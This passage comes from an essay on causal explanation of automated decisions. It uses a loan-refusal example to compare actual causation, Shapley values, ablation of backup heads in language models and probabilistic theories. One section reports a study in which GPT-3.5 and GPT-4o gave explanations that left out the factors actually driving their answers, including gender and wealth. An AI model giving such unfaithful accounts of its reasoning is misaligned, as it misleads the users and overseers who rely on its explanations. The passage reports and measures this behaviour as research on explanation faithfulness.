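Suppose the auditor's model contains only M, F and the decision D, with D = 1 if either M or F is 1. Setting either M or F to 0 leaves the other at 1, so the refusal stands. Neither is now a cause by itself, but the two together are. The result is the same for the lender, the twin, the parallel version and the lookup table, although nothing about Ana or the programs has changed.

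To restore the original verdict on the two-check lender, the auditor must include B in the model, because the test holds B at 0. Putting R back is not enough. For the twin, the auditor needs R. In both programs, the model must include the result of the check that did not act. This is a problem for anyone who builds explanations from a log of the steps that contributed to the output, because such a log omits the variable needed to show that the check that acted was the cause.

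Many explanation tools avoid naming causes and instead give each input a share of the credit. SHAP, a popular example, uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. To calculate them for Ana, start from a baseline applicant with M = 0 and F = 0, who gets a loan, and add her two problems one at a time. If M comes first, it turns the loan into a refusal and earns a credit of 1, after which F changes nothing and earns 0. If F comes first, F earns 1 and M earns 0. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

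value of M = (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½

value of F = (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = ½

| Program | Decision for Ana if M is set to 0 | Halpern–Pearl cause among M and F | Shapley values of M and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check lender | Refused | M | ½ and ½ |
| Twin | Refused | F | ½ and ½ |
| Parallel checks | Refused | M and F jointly | ½ and ½ |
| Refuses only applicants with both problems | Loan granted | M and F, each alone | ½ and ½ |

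In the two-check lender, half the credit goes to a short file that had no influence on Ana's refusal. The last row is perhaps worse, because a program that needs both problems to refuse a loan gives the same values as one that needs either, so Ana couldn't tell from the numbers whether clearing her payment record would help. The order in which the analyst adds the inputs to the calculation is also easy to mistake for the order of the program's checks, but the two are unconnected.

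Averaging is not really the cause of this. Suppose the analyst instead calculates Shapley values for R and B, changing them from a baseline of 0 to Ana's values. In the two-check lender, R gets 1 and B gets 0. In the twin, B gets 1 and R gets 0, and with parallel checks each gets ½. The method can credit the right check once someone has opened the program and found the checks.

### Backup components in language models

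Neural networks present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers assume the counterfactual view of causation and inherit its weaknesses. They commonly use ablation, removing a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and observing the change in the output. If several components are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing any one of them changes little, and the researcher may conclude that none of them matters.

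In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together, though either rock alone would have been enough. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be able to push a third almost to its maximum, so that the second adds little. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, while both promote the names of countries. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, which is why Mueller recommends varied test data.

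If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air, the case becomes one of preemption. Mueller considers this already established in language models and cites two findings from 2023. Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small. A head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

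*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the GPT-2 case. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three main heads help write the correct name, and earlier work had identified eight backups. Normally the model scores the correct name 2.57 points above the competing one. Removing all three main heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

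In Ana's case, simple ablation misses both the main component and the backup, and Gong and colleagues argue that it understates both in GPT-2. Mueller's expectation that it will find the main component in such cases and miss only the backup therefore seems too optimistic.

To address this, they measured each remaining head's effect with and without the main heads in place, and looked for heads whose effect grew when the main heads were gone. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the growth was a response to losing the main heads in particular. They also froze the selected heads at their original outputs after removing the main ones. The margin dropped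 by a further 0.9, which is good evidence that the change in the selected heads sustained the answer.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests across four other kinds of mechanism, and growth correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads they selected completed a circuit better than randomly chosen heads did, but in three of those models the selected heads did no better than the obvious next candidates.

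These heads also may not be backups in the way that Ana's file check is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a researcher removes the main component. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

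Instead of deleting these core neurons, they adjusted the neurons' signal by degrees. At a dose of 1 the signal had its natural value, at 0 it favoured neither answer, and at −1 it had the value that belonged to the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict at each dose λ, and fitted a line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is neutral, and γ is the strength and direction of its response to that signal. The measured contributions lay close to straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on when the core fails should stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights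 because they oppose the core's signal even when nobody has interfered with the model.

A counterweight can be mistaken for a backup. Suppose the core adds 4 points to an answer, a counterweight subtracts three quarters of whatever the core adds, and the rest of the model adds 5. The total is 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. If the core is removed, the counterweight has nothing to subtract, so the total falls by only 1, to 5. A researcher who expected it to fall by 4 might think that another component had added the missing 3 points, although none had.

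If this is what happens, it would be false to say that the backup in these models' decisions "stood by and did not act", because the component acted in the other direction. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, and seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues call the backup heads dormant, but their own figures show those heads contributing 0.57 before any heads were removed, and the contribution grew gradually as they removed more of the main heads. A sloping line fits these results at least as well as a switch from inactive to active does.

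Still, the new account rests mainly on one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the high proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The lines predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model, but other smooth curves might have done so too. The compensation itself is well established, but its causal type remains uncertain.

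### Causes that act together

Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model, meaning a group of components that act at the same time and are each sufficient for the same effect, though researchers had found preemption and plenty of redundancy in language models. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a difference that ablation can measure.

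*Representation in large language models* (2025) goes much further and calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks. But it uses the word interchangeably with "redundancy", which is a weaker property because two components can carry the same information without either being enough to produce the output.

A researcher can find components that are each sufficient by denoising, which takes a value from the run under study and puts it into a run on a contrasting input. This is the opposite of noising, such as the patch that put another applicant's R = 0 into Ana's run. If the auditor puts Ana's R into a run on an applicant with no problems, the two-check lender refuses that applicant, while Ana's B has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. In the twin, only Ana's B leads to a refusal. With parallel checks, either value does. Denoising distinguishes all three programs without holding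 a backup fixed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two directions differ by exactly the interaction term they identified in activation patching:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For R in the two-check lender, this is 0 = 1 + (−1). Researchers found that a negative interaction of this kind hides the backup heads in GPT-2 from noising. Denoising also misses some components, because it scores a component near zero if the component matters only when others are also active, as with some GPT-2 heads that detect repeated names. The choice between noising and denoising can change the results a great deal. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings of heads on the name task was only 0.15.

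Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort a circuit's connections into logical types. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND gates, where the receiving component needs every input, and those found only by denoising as OR gates, where any one input is enough. They labelled connections found by both methods as additive. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the name task. An OR gate's inputs nearly always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function.

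This is close to what Mueller said was missing. A completely dormant backup would have the same value in both runs, like Ana's B, so denoising would not detect it. If two connections pass the test, both must have carried the information in the original run, which suggests overdetermination rather than preemption.

However, the classification can put additive connections in the wrong category if the noising and denoising circuits differ in size. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the two circuits match best when they have equal numbers of connections. Their results are reasonable evidence of simultaneous overdetermination in a language model, but GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so Mueller's concession about large models still holds.

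Redundancy can involve many more than two components. In the specially designed network of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single readable unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of log-probability), because training had spread each feature over many units. The paper recommends removing the feature from all of them at once, which treats the group as one variable. Removing both of Ana's problems together works for the same reason.

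Redundant causes are much easier to find among inputs. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) studies a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "this movie is horribly bad", either "horribly" or "bad" is enough to signal a negative view, whereas the meaning of "not bad" depends on the two words together. But testing the words cannot show whether the model used both "horribly" and "bad" or one took precedence, just as testing M and F cannot show which check caused Ana to be refused.

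### When a chain of dependence breaks

Lewis's answer to preemption doesn't require holding anything fixed. He counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of counterfactual dependence links them, even if the last event doesn't depend directly on the first. Ana's refusal depends on the value of R that the final sum reads, that value depends on the payment check's result, and the result depends on her missed payments, so her missed payments count as a cause. No such chain starts from her short file, because with R at 1 the backup would have given B = 0 whatever the file contained.

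But this answer makes causation transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Mueller repeats another of Hall's examples to show the problem. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. Transitivity then implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, which is odd because the hiker would have been fine without it.

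The lender also refuses Ben, an applicant with a short file and no missed payments. His clean payment record gives R = 0, so the backup check runs and detects his short file, which leads the program to refuse him. The backup's result depends on his clean record, and his refusal depends on the backup's result. Yet his refusal does not depend on his clean record, because the payment check would have refused him if he had missed payments. His clean record is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because setting M to 1 never gets him the loan, whichever variables the tester holds at their actual values.

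Mueller lists conditions, due to Halpern, that guarantee that dependence carries through from X to Z by way of Y:

- X = x₁ leads to Y = y₁, which leads to Z = z₁.
- X = x₂ leads to Y = y₂.
- X = x₂ and Y = y₂ together lead to Z = z₂, which differs from z₁.

Let X be Ben's payment record, Y the backup's result and Z the decision. His clean record leads to B = 1 and a refusal. Missed payments would lead to B = 0, which meets the next condition. But missed payments with B = 0 also lead to a refusal, so z₂ equals z₁ and the guarantee fails.

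Halpern has another set of conditions that is easier to apply to a diagram. X must be able to bring about every value of Y, and every path from X to Z must pass through Y. Ben's case fails these conditions too, because one path from his payment record to the final sum goes through R and bypasses the backup.

Mueller thinks neural networks will rarely meet either set, because many neurons influence each intermediate value and the number of alternative paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two components. The exception is a bottleneck through which everything must pass. One candidate is the full residual vector, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, but it is very hard to interpret as a single variable. Most chains may still hold, but without a guarantee a researcher has to test a chain from end to end as well as link by link.

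A researcher who keeps only the components that affect the final output may also lose the steps that explain how those components came about. Mueller gives the example of a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which Marks and colleagues found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. After items 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". One part of the circuit copies earlier elements of the list, and another promotes whatever comes next in a sequence. The component responsible for succession appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it.

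When Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the succession component instead of the final prediction, the missing steps appeared. Components in the earliest layer (layer 0) detected particular numbers, those in layer 1 detected sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 detected increasing sequences. A parallel chain went from commas in general to commas inside lists of numbers. These details also narrowed the interpretation of the succession component, which turned out to respond mainly to numerical succession.

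The new circuit also contained components that respond to numbers inside a particular citation format, which probably reflect the test data more than how the model counts. Mueller labelled the components by inspecting them, so the account of the layers is partly a matter of judgement. Including every local dependency would make any circuit unreadable, and Mueller suggests keeping those that explain the behaviour across varied data. The layer-1 and layer-2 steps seem worth keeping for someone who wants to know how the model reached "4", but someone who only wants to know which parts to edit could probably do without them.

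### Explanations built from actual causes

An actual cause shows what made the difference in one case, but it doesn't promise that the same factor would be enough next time. Several definitions of explanation add a requirement of sufficiency. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses a loan example to show that sufficiency has more than one meaning. A bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

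and an applicant's savings are 30% of their income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so the bank will lend.

Suppose the bank explains that this income and deposit are sufficient for a loan. That is true if nobody interferes with the savings. But the applicant might conclude that they don't need to keep so much in the account and spend 20,000. The total would then drop to 150,000 and the bank would refuse the loan. The bank is claiming what Beckers calls weak sufficiency. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, because they guarantee the loan whatever happens to the other variables.

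Between these, Beckers defines strong sufficiency, in which the explanation also includes the variables that people must leave alone. These variables form the network that carries the cause's influence to the outcome, and the cause must fix all their values whatever values the variables outside the network take. The explanation for the bank's applicant would have to include "as long as you don't touch your savings". An actual cause is then, roughly, a part of a good sufficient explanation for which some other value would not have made the explanation better.

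Beckers is concerned with facts about applicants, but strong sufficiency can also be applied to the lender's internal process. Missed payments are strongly sufficient for refusal along the path through R, since M = 1 fixes R = 1 and the program then refuses whatever F and B are. A short file is not strongly sufficient along any path, because the payment check can always switch the backup off. In the twin, of the two, only the short file is strongly sufficient. With parallel checks, each is strongly sufficient independently of the other. This is closer to what many people would say about two rocks hitting a bottle than the Halpern–Pearl definition, which makes the two a joint cause.

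Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have applied Halpern's definition of explanation to image classifiers. The definition combines a sufficiency condition with an actual-cause condition, and both apply across the cases that the person asking considers possible. If a classifier returns "no tumour" for a scan, an explanation would be a smallest set of image regions that guarantees this answer across the scans under consideration and includes part of an actual cause of the answer. The range of scans matters because tumours are rare. If the person considers only healthy scans, nothing in the image is needed to guarantee "no tumour".

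Finding actual causes takes a lot of computation. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value or follow its equation, so n variables give about 3ⁿ combinations, or 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables. Strobel and colleagues developed a method for neural networks that avoids trying the combinations one by one. For each candidate cause, it leaves the roles of the other variables open and calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could give across the remaining combinations. If every output in that range gives the original outcome, the method discards all of those combinations. If every output gives a different outcome, the method has found a cause. If the range includes both, the method settles the role of one more variable and calculates again.

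In one of their examples, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. The applicant's high expenses are an actual cause of the high-risk rating, because changing them alone brings the score below the limit. Negative cash flow is also an actual cause, but changing it alone leaves the score above the limit, because for this applicant the change brings on a different risk factor, unsecured exposure. Holding unsecured exposure at its actual value reveals the effect of cash flow, much as holding B at 0 reveals the effect in Ana's case.

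Strobel and colleagues allowed 180 seconds for each case. On artificial problems with 6 to 28 input variables, the method found every minimal cause in every run, with median times from 3.6 to 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all timed out at 34. Trying every combination took a median of 92 seconds at 20 variables, compared with 5.8 for the new method, and failed at 22 or more. When the search was limited to causes of at most eight variables, the new method worked with up to 38 variables in almost all runs, and with up to 56 in some.

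They also tested it on a network that flags American households receiving food assistance for a review of possible benefit errors. The median time was 4.6 seconds. The method needs a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which came from the programme's regulations. Ignoring those relations raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious when checked against the causal model. Even 23 causes is a lot for an explanation. A complete list is useful to an auditor, but a household would need someone to choose among them.

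The search looks for causes only among the inputs. Enlarging the network to 8,160 internal units had little effect on the running time because the method never assigns roles to those units. In Ana's case, it would report her two problems as a joint cause whichever program the bank ran. To find out which check acted, an auditor would have to include the internal steps as variables, and 8,160 of them would give about 3⁸¹⁶⁰ combinations. Someone would first have to group the units into a few dozen meaningful parts.

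## Causes as what makes the decision more likely

Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it. Probabilistic theories of causation allow for this by requiring only that a cause make its effect more likely. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the first full theory of this kind, which appeared in 1956, and Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C is a cause of E if three conditions hold:

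1. C happens before E.
2. P(E | C) > P(E | not C).
3. No event that happens earlier than C, or at the same time, screens C off from E.

The definition needs the condition about time because probability raising works in both directions. If smoking makes cancer more likely, then having cancer also makes it more likely that someone smoked.

An event S screens C off from E if, once we know that S occurred, learning that C occurred doesn't change the probability of E:

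P(E | C and S) = P(E | S)

This often happens when S is a common cause of C and E. In the barometer example, air pressure screens the needle off from the storm, because once we know the pressure has dropped, we learn nothing more about the weather from the needle. It also happens when S is a step between C and E. If smoking caused cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, the tar would screen smoking off from cancer. Smoking would still be a cause, which is why the definition considers only events that are no later than C.

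Suppose that 20% of the lender's applicants have missed payments (M = 1), half have a short credit file (F = 1), and the two problems are independent. Suppose also that the two-check lender puts a "late payer" label on a clerk's screen whenever M = 1, and that nothing in the program reads the label. The program refuses everyone with the label and half of those without it. But the missed payments came first and screen the label off, since the program refuses everyone who has missed payments whatever the screen shows. So the label isn't a cause of refusals under the definition, which is the correct result.

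The same reasoning also rules out the payment check as a genuine cause. Its result R equals M, so once we know that an applicant has missed payments, learning R tells us nothing more about the decision. In any deterministic program, the inputs fix every later step and therefore screen all of those steps off from the output. Suppes's definition is a poor guide to the decision sequence because it can't distinguish a check that affects the decision from a label that no later step uses.

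### Observing a value and setting it

An auditor can tell the check from the label by overwriting each one. The table compares the refusal rate among applicants who already have a given value with the rate when the auditor gives everyone that value.

| Variable | Refusal rate when observed at 1 | When observed at 0 | When set to 1 | When set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment check, R | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
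| Label on the screen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Backup check, B | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.2 |

Setting the label does not change the overall refusal rate of 0.6. The backup check (B) does affect refusals, but observation gives the wrong size for its effect. B is 0 for everyone with missed payments, so applicants with B = 0 are more likely than average to have missed payments, and the program refuses a third of these applicants. Setting B to 0 for everyone does not change who has missed payments, so the program refuses only the 20% who have.

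Miller's survey describes probabilistic theories as extensions of interventionist ones. This gets the history wrong, because Reichenbach and Suppes published decades before Pearl and Woodward wrote their main books on intervention. It also blurs the distinction in the table, because P(E | C) is a probability that someone could estimate just by watching. Pearl argues that the idea behind probability raising really concerns what happens when someone brings the cause about, so the condition should be

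P(E | do(C)) > P(E | do(not C))

This interventionist theory uses probabilities, but Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, notes that interventionists rarely discuss how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. They tend to judge explanations by other qualities, such as specificity, which is how much control the cause gives over the effect. Lüchinger compared formal measures of probability change and specificity and found that they don't always rise and fall together.

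### The average applicant and Ana

Nothing in the example influences both an applicant's problems and the decision, so for M and F, observing a value and setting it give the same refusal rates:

P(refusal | M = 1) − P(refusal | M = 0) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

P(refusal | F = 1) − P(refusal | F = 0) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The short file, which had no effect in Ana's case, scores higher than the missed payments that led to her refusal. The figures are the same for the twin and for the version with parallel checks.

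Papineau (2025) proves in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that, in a deterministic system, such a difference is the probability that a factor will be decisive, provided the factor is independent of the other causes. A factor is decisive when it completes a sufficient set of conditions for the outcome and no other sufficient set is present. Missed payments are decisive for the half of applicants who have long credit files, and a short file is decisive for the 80% who have no missed payments. Ana has both problems, so neither is decisive for her.

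Papineau thinks general causal claims matter mainly as guides to action for people who don't know the details of their situation. Someone who advises future applicants and knows nothing else about them should worry more about short files. But a letter to Ana concerns a decision the bank has already made, and the bank can look up what happened.

Suppose an auditor learns that R was 1 in her case. Then

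P(refusal | R = 1, F = 1) = P(refusal | R = 1, F = 0) = 1

Among applicants whom the payment check flagged (R = 1), a short file makes no difference to the decision. Knowing that the check flagged an applicant is therefore enough for the auditor to rule out the short file, even though it ranked first in the population averages. The auditor can't confirm missed payments as the cause, because every flagged applicant has missed payments and there is nobody to compare them with.

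Conditioning on a different fact about Ana, her backup result of B = 0, can make matters worse. Among applicants with B = 0, the program refuses all those with short files and only 20% of those with long ones, so a short file looks like a powerful cause of refusal. But the backup would have flagged anyone with a short file and no missed payments, so applicants with a short file and B = 0 must have missed payments. B is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and conditioning on a collider can create a correlation between its causes. If the auditor instead sets B to 0, the refusal rate is 20% with either kind of file, while missed payments raise it from 0% to 100%. Population averages can therefore mislead about a single case, and adding facts about the case is safe only if the auditor knows whether to condition on them or to hold them fixed by intervention.

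### Where the probabilities come from

Once M and F are known, the probability that the lender will refuse someone is either 0 or 1. A neural network is also deterministic if its weights and input are fixed and it makes no random choices, so in both cases any probability between 0 and 1 has to come from another source.

The probabilities could come from the spread of inputs, in which case a cause's score depends partly on who applies. If 70% of applicants had missed payments, the score for a short file would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, while the score for missed payments would stay at 0.5. The ranking would reverse without any change to the program, so a bank that explained its decisions with these scores would partly be describing its applicants.

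Language models usually calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text and choose among the pieces at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can estimate how likely each answer is by asking one question many times, without having to choose a population of questions. But if the tester also recorded the random numbers, the run would be deterministic again. The model's probabilities describe how it tends to answer and leave out the random draw that produced a particular answer.

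Probabilities can also express ignorance. An auditor who knows only that the two-check lender refused someone should think it one-third likely that the payment check caused the refusal, since 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = ⅓. Reading R would change this probability to 0 or 1 without changing anything about the refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of probabilistic theories have wanted objective probabilities because they take causal relations to be objective. Brian Skyrms, an exception, used the degrees of belief of a certain kind of rational agent. Anyone explaining Ana's refusal shouldn't use probabilities that express an auditor's ignorance, at least not without saying that they describe the auditor.

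### Comparing the reasons a model gives with measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used repeated answers to test how language models explain their answers. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the woman had the other candidate's age and skills, but the model still chose her 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

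Their method generalises this test. It works with concepts, such as the candidates' ages, rather than with individual words:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and some other values each could have.
2. The helper rewrites the question, removing or replacing one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
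4. The helper judges which concepts each explanation presents as having influenced the answer.

The measured effect of a concept is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes:

measured effect = average of D(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The implied effect is the proportion of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, and a negative score means they tend to cite the less influential ones. Because 50 answers give noisy estimates, Matton and colleagues fitted a statistical model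 that pools information across questions.

They tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social biases and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

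The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, explaining that what the two men were doing was ambiguous. But the men's tasks had a measured effect of only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for their wealth, which GPT-4o never mentioned in its explanations. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid questions of this kind that mention social identity.

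In a medical case, Claude's explanations never cited the patient's mental state on arrival, although this had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A single score can hide differences of this kind. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social-bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, and concealing social bias seems worse than concealing caution. The score also means little when no concept has much effect. On the bake-sale question, all three of Claude's measured effects were 0.03, but it still scored 0.45, probably because the statistical model also used Claude's results on other questions.

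The method measures probabilities, but it is interventionist because the tester sets each concept rather than waiting for it to vary. It therefore has the same difficulty with backups as the simple counterfactual test. Both of Ana's problems would have a measured effect of 0, so a truthful letter about missed payments would get no credit. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together to deal with correlated concepts, but in Ana's case this still wouldn't show which check produced the decision.

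### Probabilistic Causal Impact

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) combine probability with the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. This is preemption again, and under the definition her gender is the actual cause for the same reason that Ana's missed payments were. The fact held fixed here is that Alice never failed a credit check.

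The Halpern–Pearl definition asks whether holding some set of variables fixed, known as a witness set, reveals that the outcome depends on the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues ask how often it does so, and call the result Probabilistic Causal Impact. To score a factor, a computer repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws values for whatever is random in the causal model.
2. It draws a set of suspected causes that includes the factor, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
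3. It runs the model once with the suspects at their actual values and once with them at other values.
4. It records a success if the actual outcome occurs in the run with actual values and not in the other run.

The score is the success rate multiplied by the probability that a randomly drawn set of suspects includes the factor. Other scoring rules allow for outcomes with more than two values.

Averaging can discount freak circumstances. In one example, someone drops a match far from a petrol station, a passing squirrel's tail catches fire, and the squirrel runs to the station and sets it alight. A definition that requires only that some witness set exists gives the same result as if the person had dropped the match beside the pump, whereas a weighted average can assign less responsibility.

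For Ana, let M and F be the suspects and B the only possible witness, and give every combination the same weight. With her actual values, the two-check lender always refuses. With other values, the results are:

| What changes | B follows its equation | B stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| M only | Refused | Loan granted |
| F only | Refused | Refused |
| M and F | Loan granted | Loan granted |

Each of the six results has a weight of 1/6. Three of the loans involve changing M, so missed payments score ½. Two involve changing F, so a short file scores ⅓. This order is right, and it depends on the witness, because the two would tie without the second column of results.

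Still, a third is a high score for something that had no influence. Both loans credited to the short file come from changing M at the same time. If the analyst changes only one suspect at a time, missed payments score ¼ and the short file scores 0. Readers therefore need to know whether the analyst changed the suspects one at a time or together.

Urbaniak and colleagues intend a blocked cause to keep some responsibility, which is reasonable in a probabilistic setting. In another version of their example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, so Alice's credit might have mattered. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it, is 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit, which wrongly ranks her credit above her gender. Probabilistic Causal Impact gives 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, but without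 the witness it would also rank credit higher.

However, repeating the calculation for credit shows that nearly four-fifths of its score comes from simulated cases in which the bank doesn't check Alice. Credit gets a share in those cases only because the method sometimes changes her gender as well. So the possibility that the bank would have checked her explains little of the score.

The method's main practical advantage is speed. In their benchmark, exact enumeration of actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. Their method reached between 73 and 145 variables within a one-hour limit, and still attributed 85% of cases correctly at 89 variables. However, sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare witness set reveals, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as enumeration. The method also needs a full causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different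 conditions.

### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

A more basic objection to probabilistic theories is that some causes make their effects less likely. Suppose the bank changes the two-check lender so that applicants with missed payments go to a human reviewer, who refuses 70% of them. The backup check handles everyone else and refuses 95% of those with short files. Ana has missed payments and a short file, and the reviewer refuses her. Her missed payments led to this refusal, yet they lowered its probability from 95% to 70%.

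Some apparent cases of this kind disappear when we look at the population more carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines that smokers mostly live in the country and that city pollution causes even more cancer than smoking does. Smokers might then have less cancer overall, although smoking raises the risk in both places. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and philosophers responded by comparing people within the same background context. They disagreed about how many contexts a cause must pass:

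| Proposal | Requirement for a cause | Missed payments in the bank with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cartwright | Raises the probability in every context | Not a cause |
| Brian Skyrms | Raises it in at least one context and lowers it in none | Not a cause |
| Ellery Eells | Counts as "mixed" if its effect varies between contexts | Mixed cause |
| John Dupré | Raises it on average across contexts | Cause |

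The verdicts differ because missed payments raise the refusal rate from 0 to 0.7 for people with long files but lower it for people with short ones. The average refusal rate, which Dupré uses, is 0.7 with missed payments and 0.475 without. He argued that we wouldn't deny that smoking causes cancer just because a rare gene made smoking protective. This is a good point about general claims, but Ana has a short file, and missed payments still lower the probability of refusal for people with short files.

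A better reply for single cases is to hold part of the process fixed, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does. If the backup check stays inactive, as it did when the bank refused Ana, missed payments raise her probability of refusal from 0 to 0.7. The same approach works for an example that Papineau takes from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. If the two effects cancel out, women who take the pill get no more clots than those who don't. But among women who are not pregnant, those who take the pill get more clots than those who don't, which shows the pill's direct effect.

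Papineau, who once defended a probabilistic theory, now thinks that such cases refute the attempt to reduce causation to correlations. On his view, X causes Y if X comes before Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose outside influences are independent of one another. Correlations are evidence of this structure but can also conceal it. In an example he takes from Pearl, a bell rings if two fair coins land the same way up. Each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, but neither coin's result alone changes the probability that it rings, which is ½.

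Other accounts still use probabilities but don't require a cause to make its effect more likely. Eells distinguishes whether a factor is relevant from whether it makes the effect more or less likely. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, proposes that causal claims convey information about how the probability of the effect varies with the cause. For people with short files, that information is a refusal rate of 0.95 without missed payments and 0.7 with them. This is accurate and would be useful to applicants, but on its own it would suggest that missing payments had helped Ana. To explain why the bank refused her, the letter would also have to mention the reviewer.

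## Causes as what passes something on to the decision

Probabilities describe what tends to happen, so they can mislead about a single refusal like Ana's. Transference theories start from the single case and treat a cause as something that passes a quantity to its effect, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another. Whether Ana's missed payments caused the refusal would then depend only on what passed from step to step while the program ran, not on what the backup check would have done otherwise. This suits anyone reconstructing a decision sequence, as long as computations contain something that one step can pass to the next.

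### Energy, marks and conserved quantities

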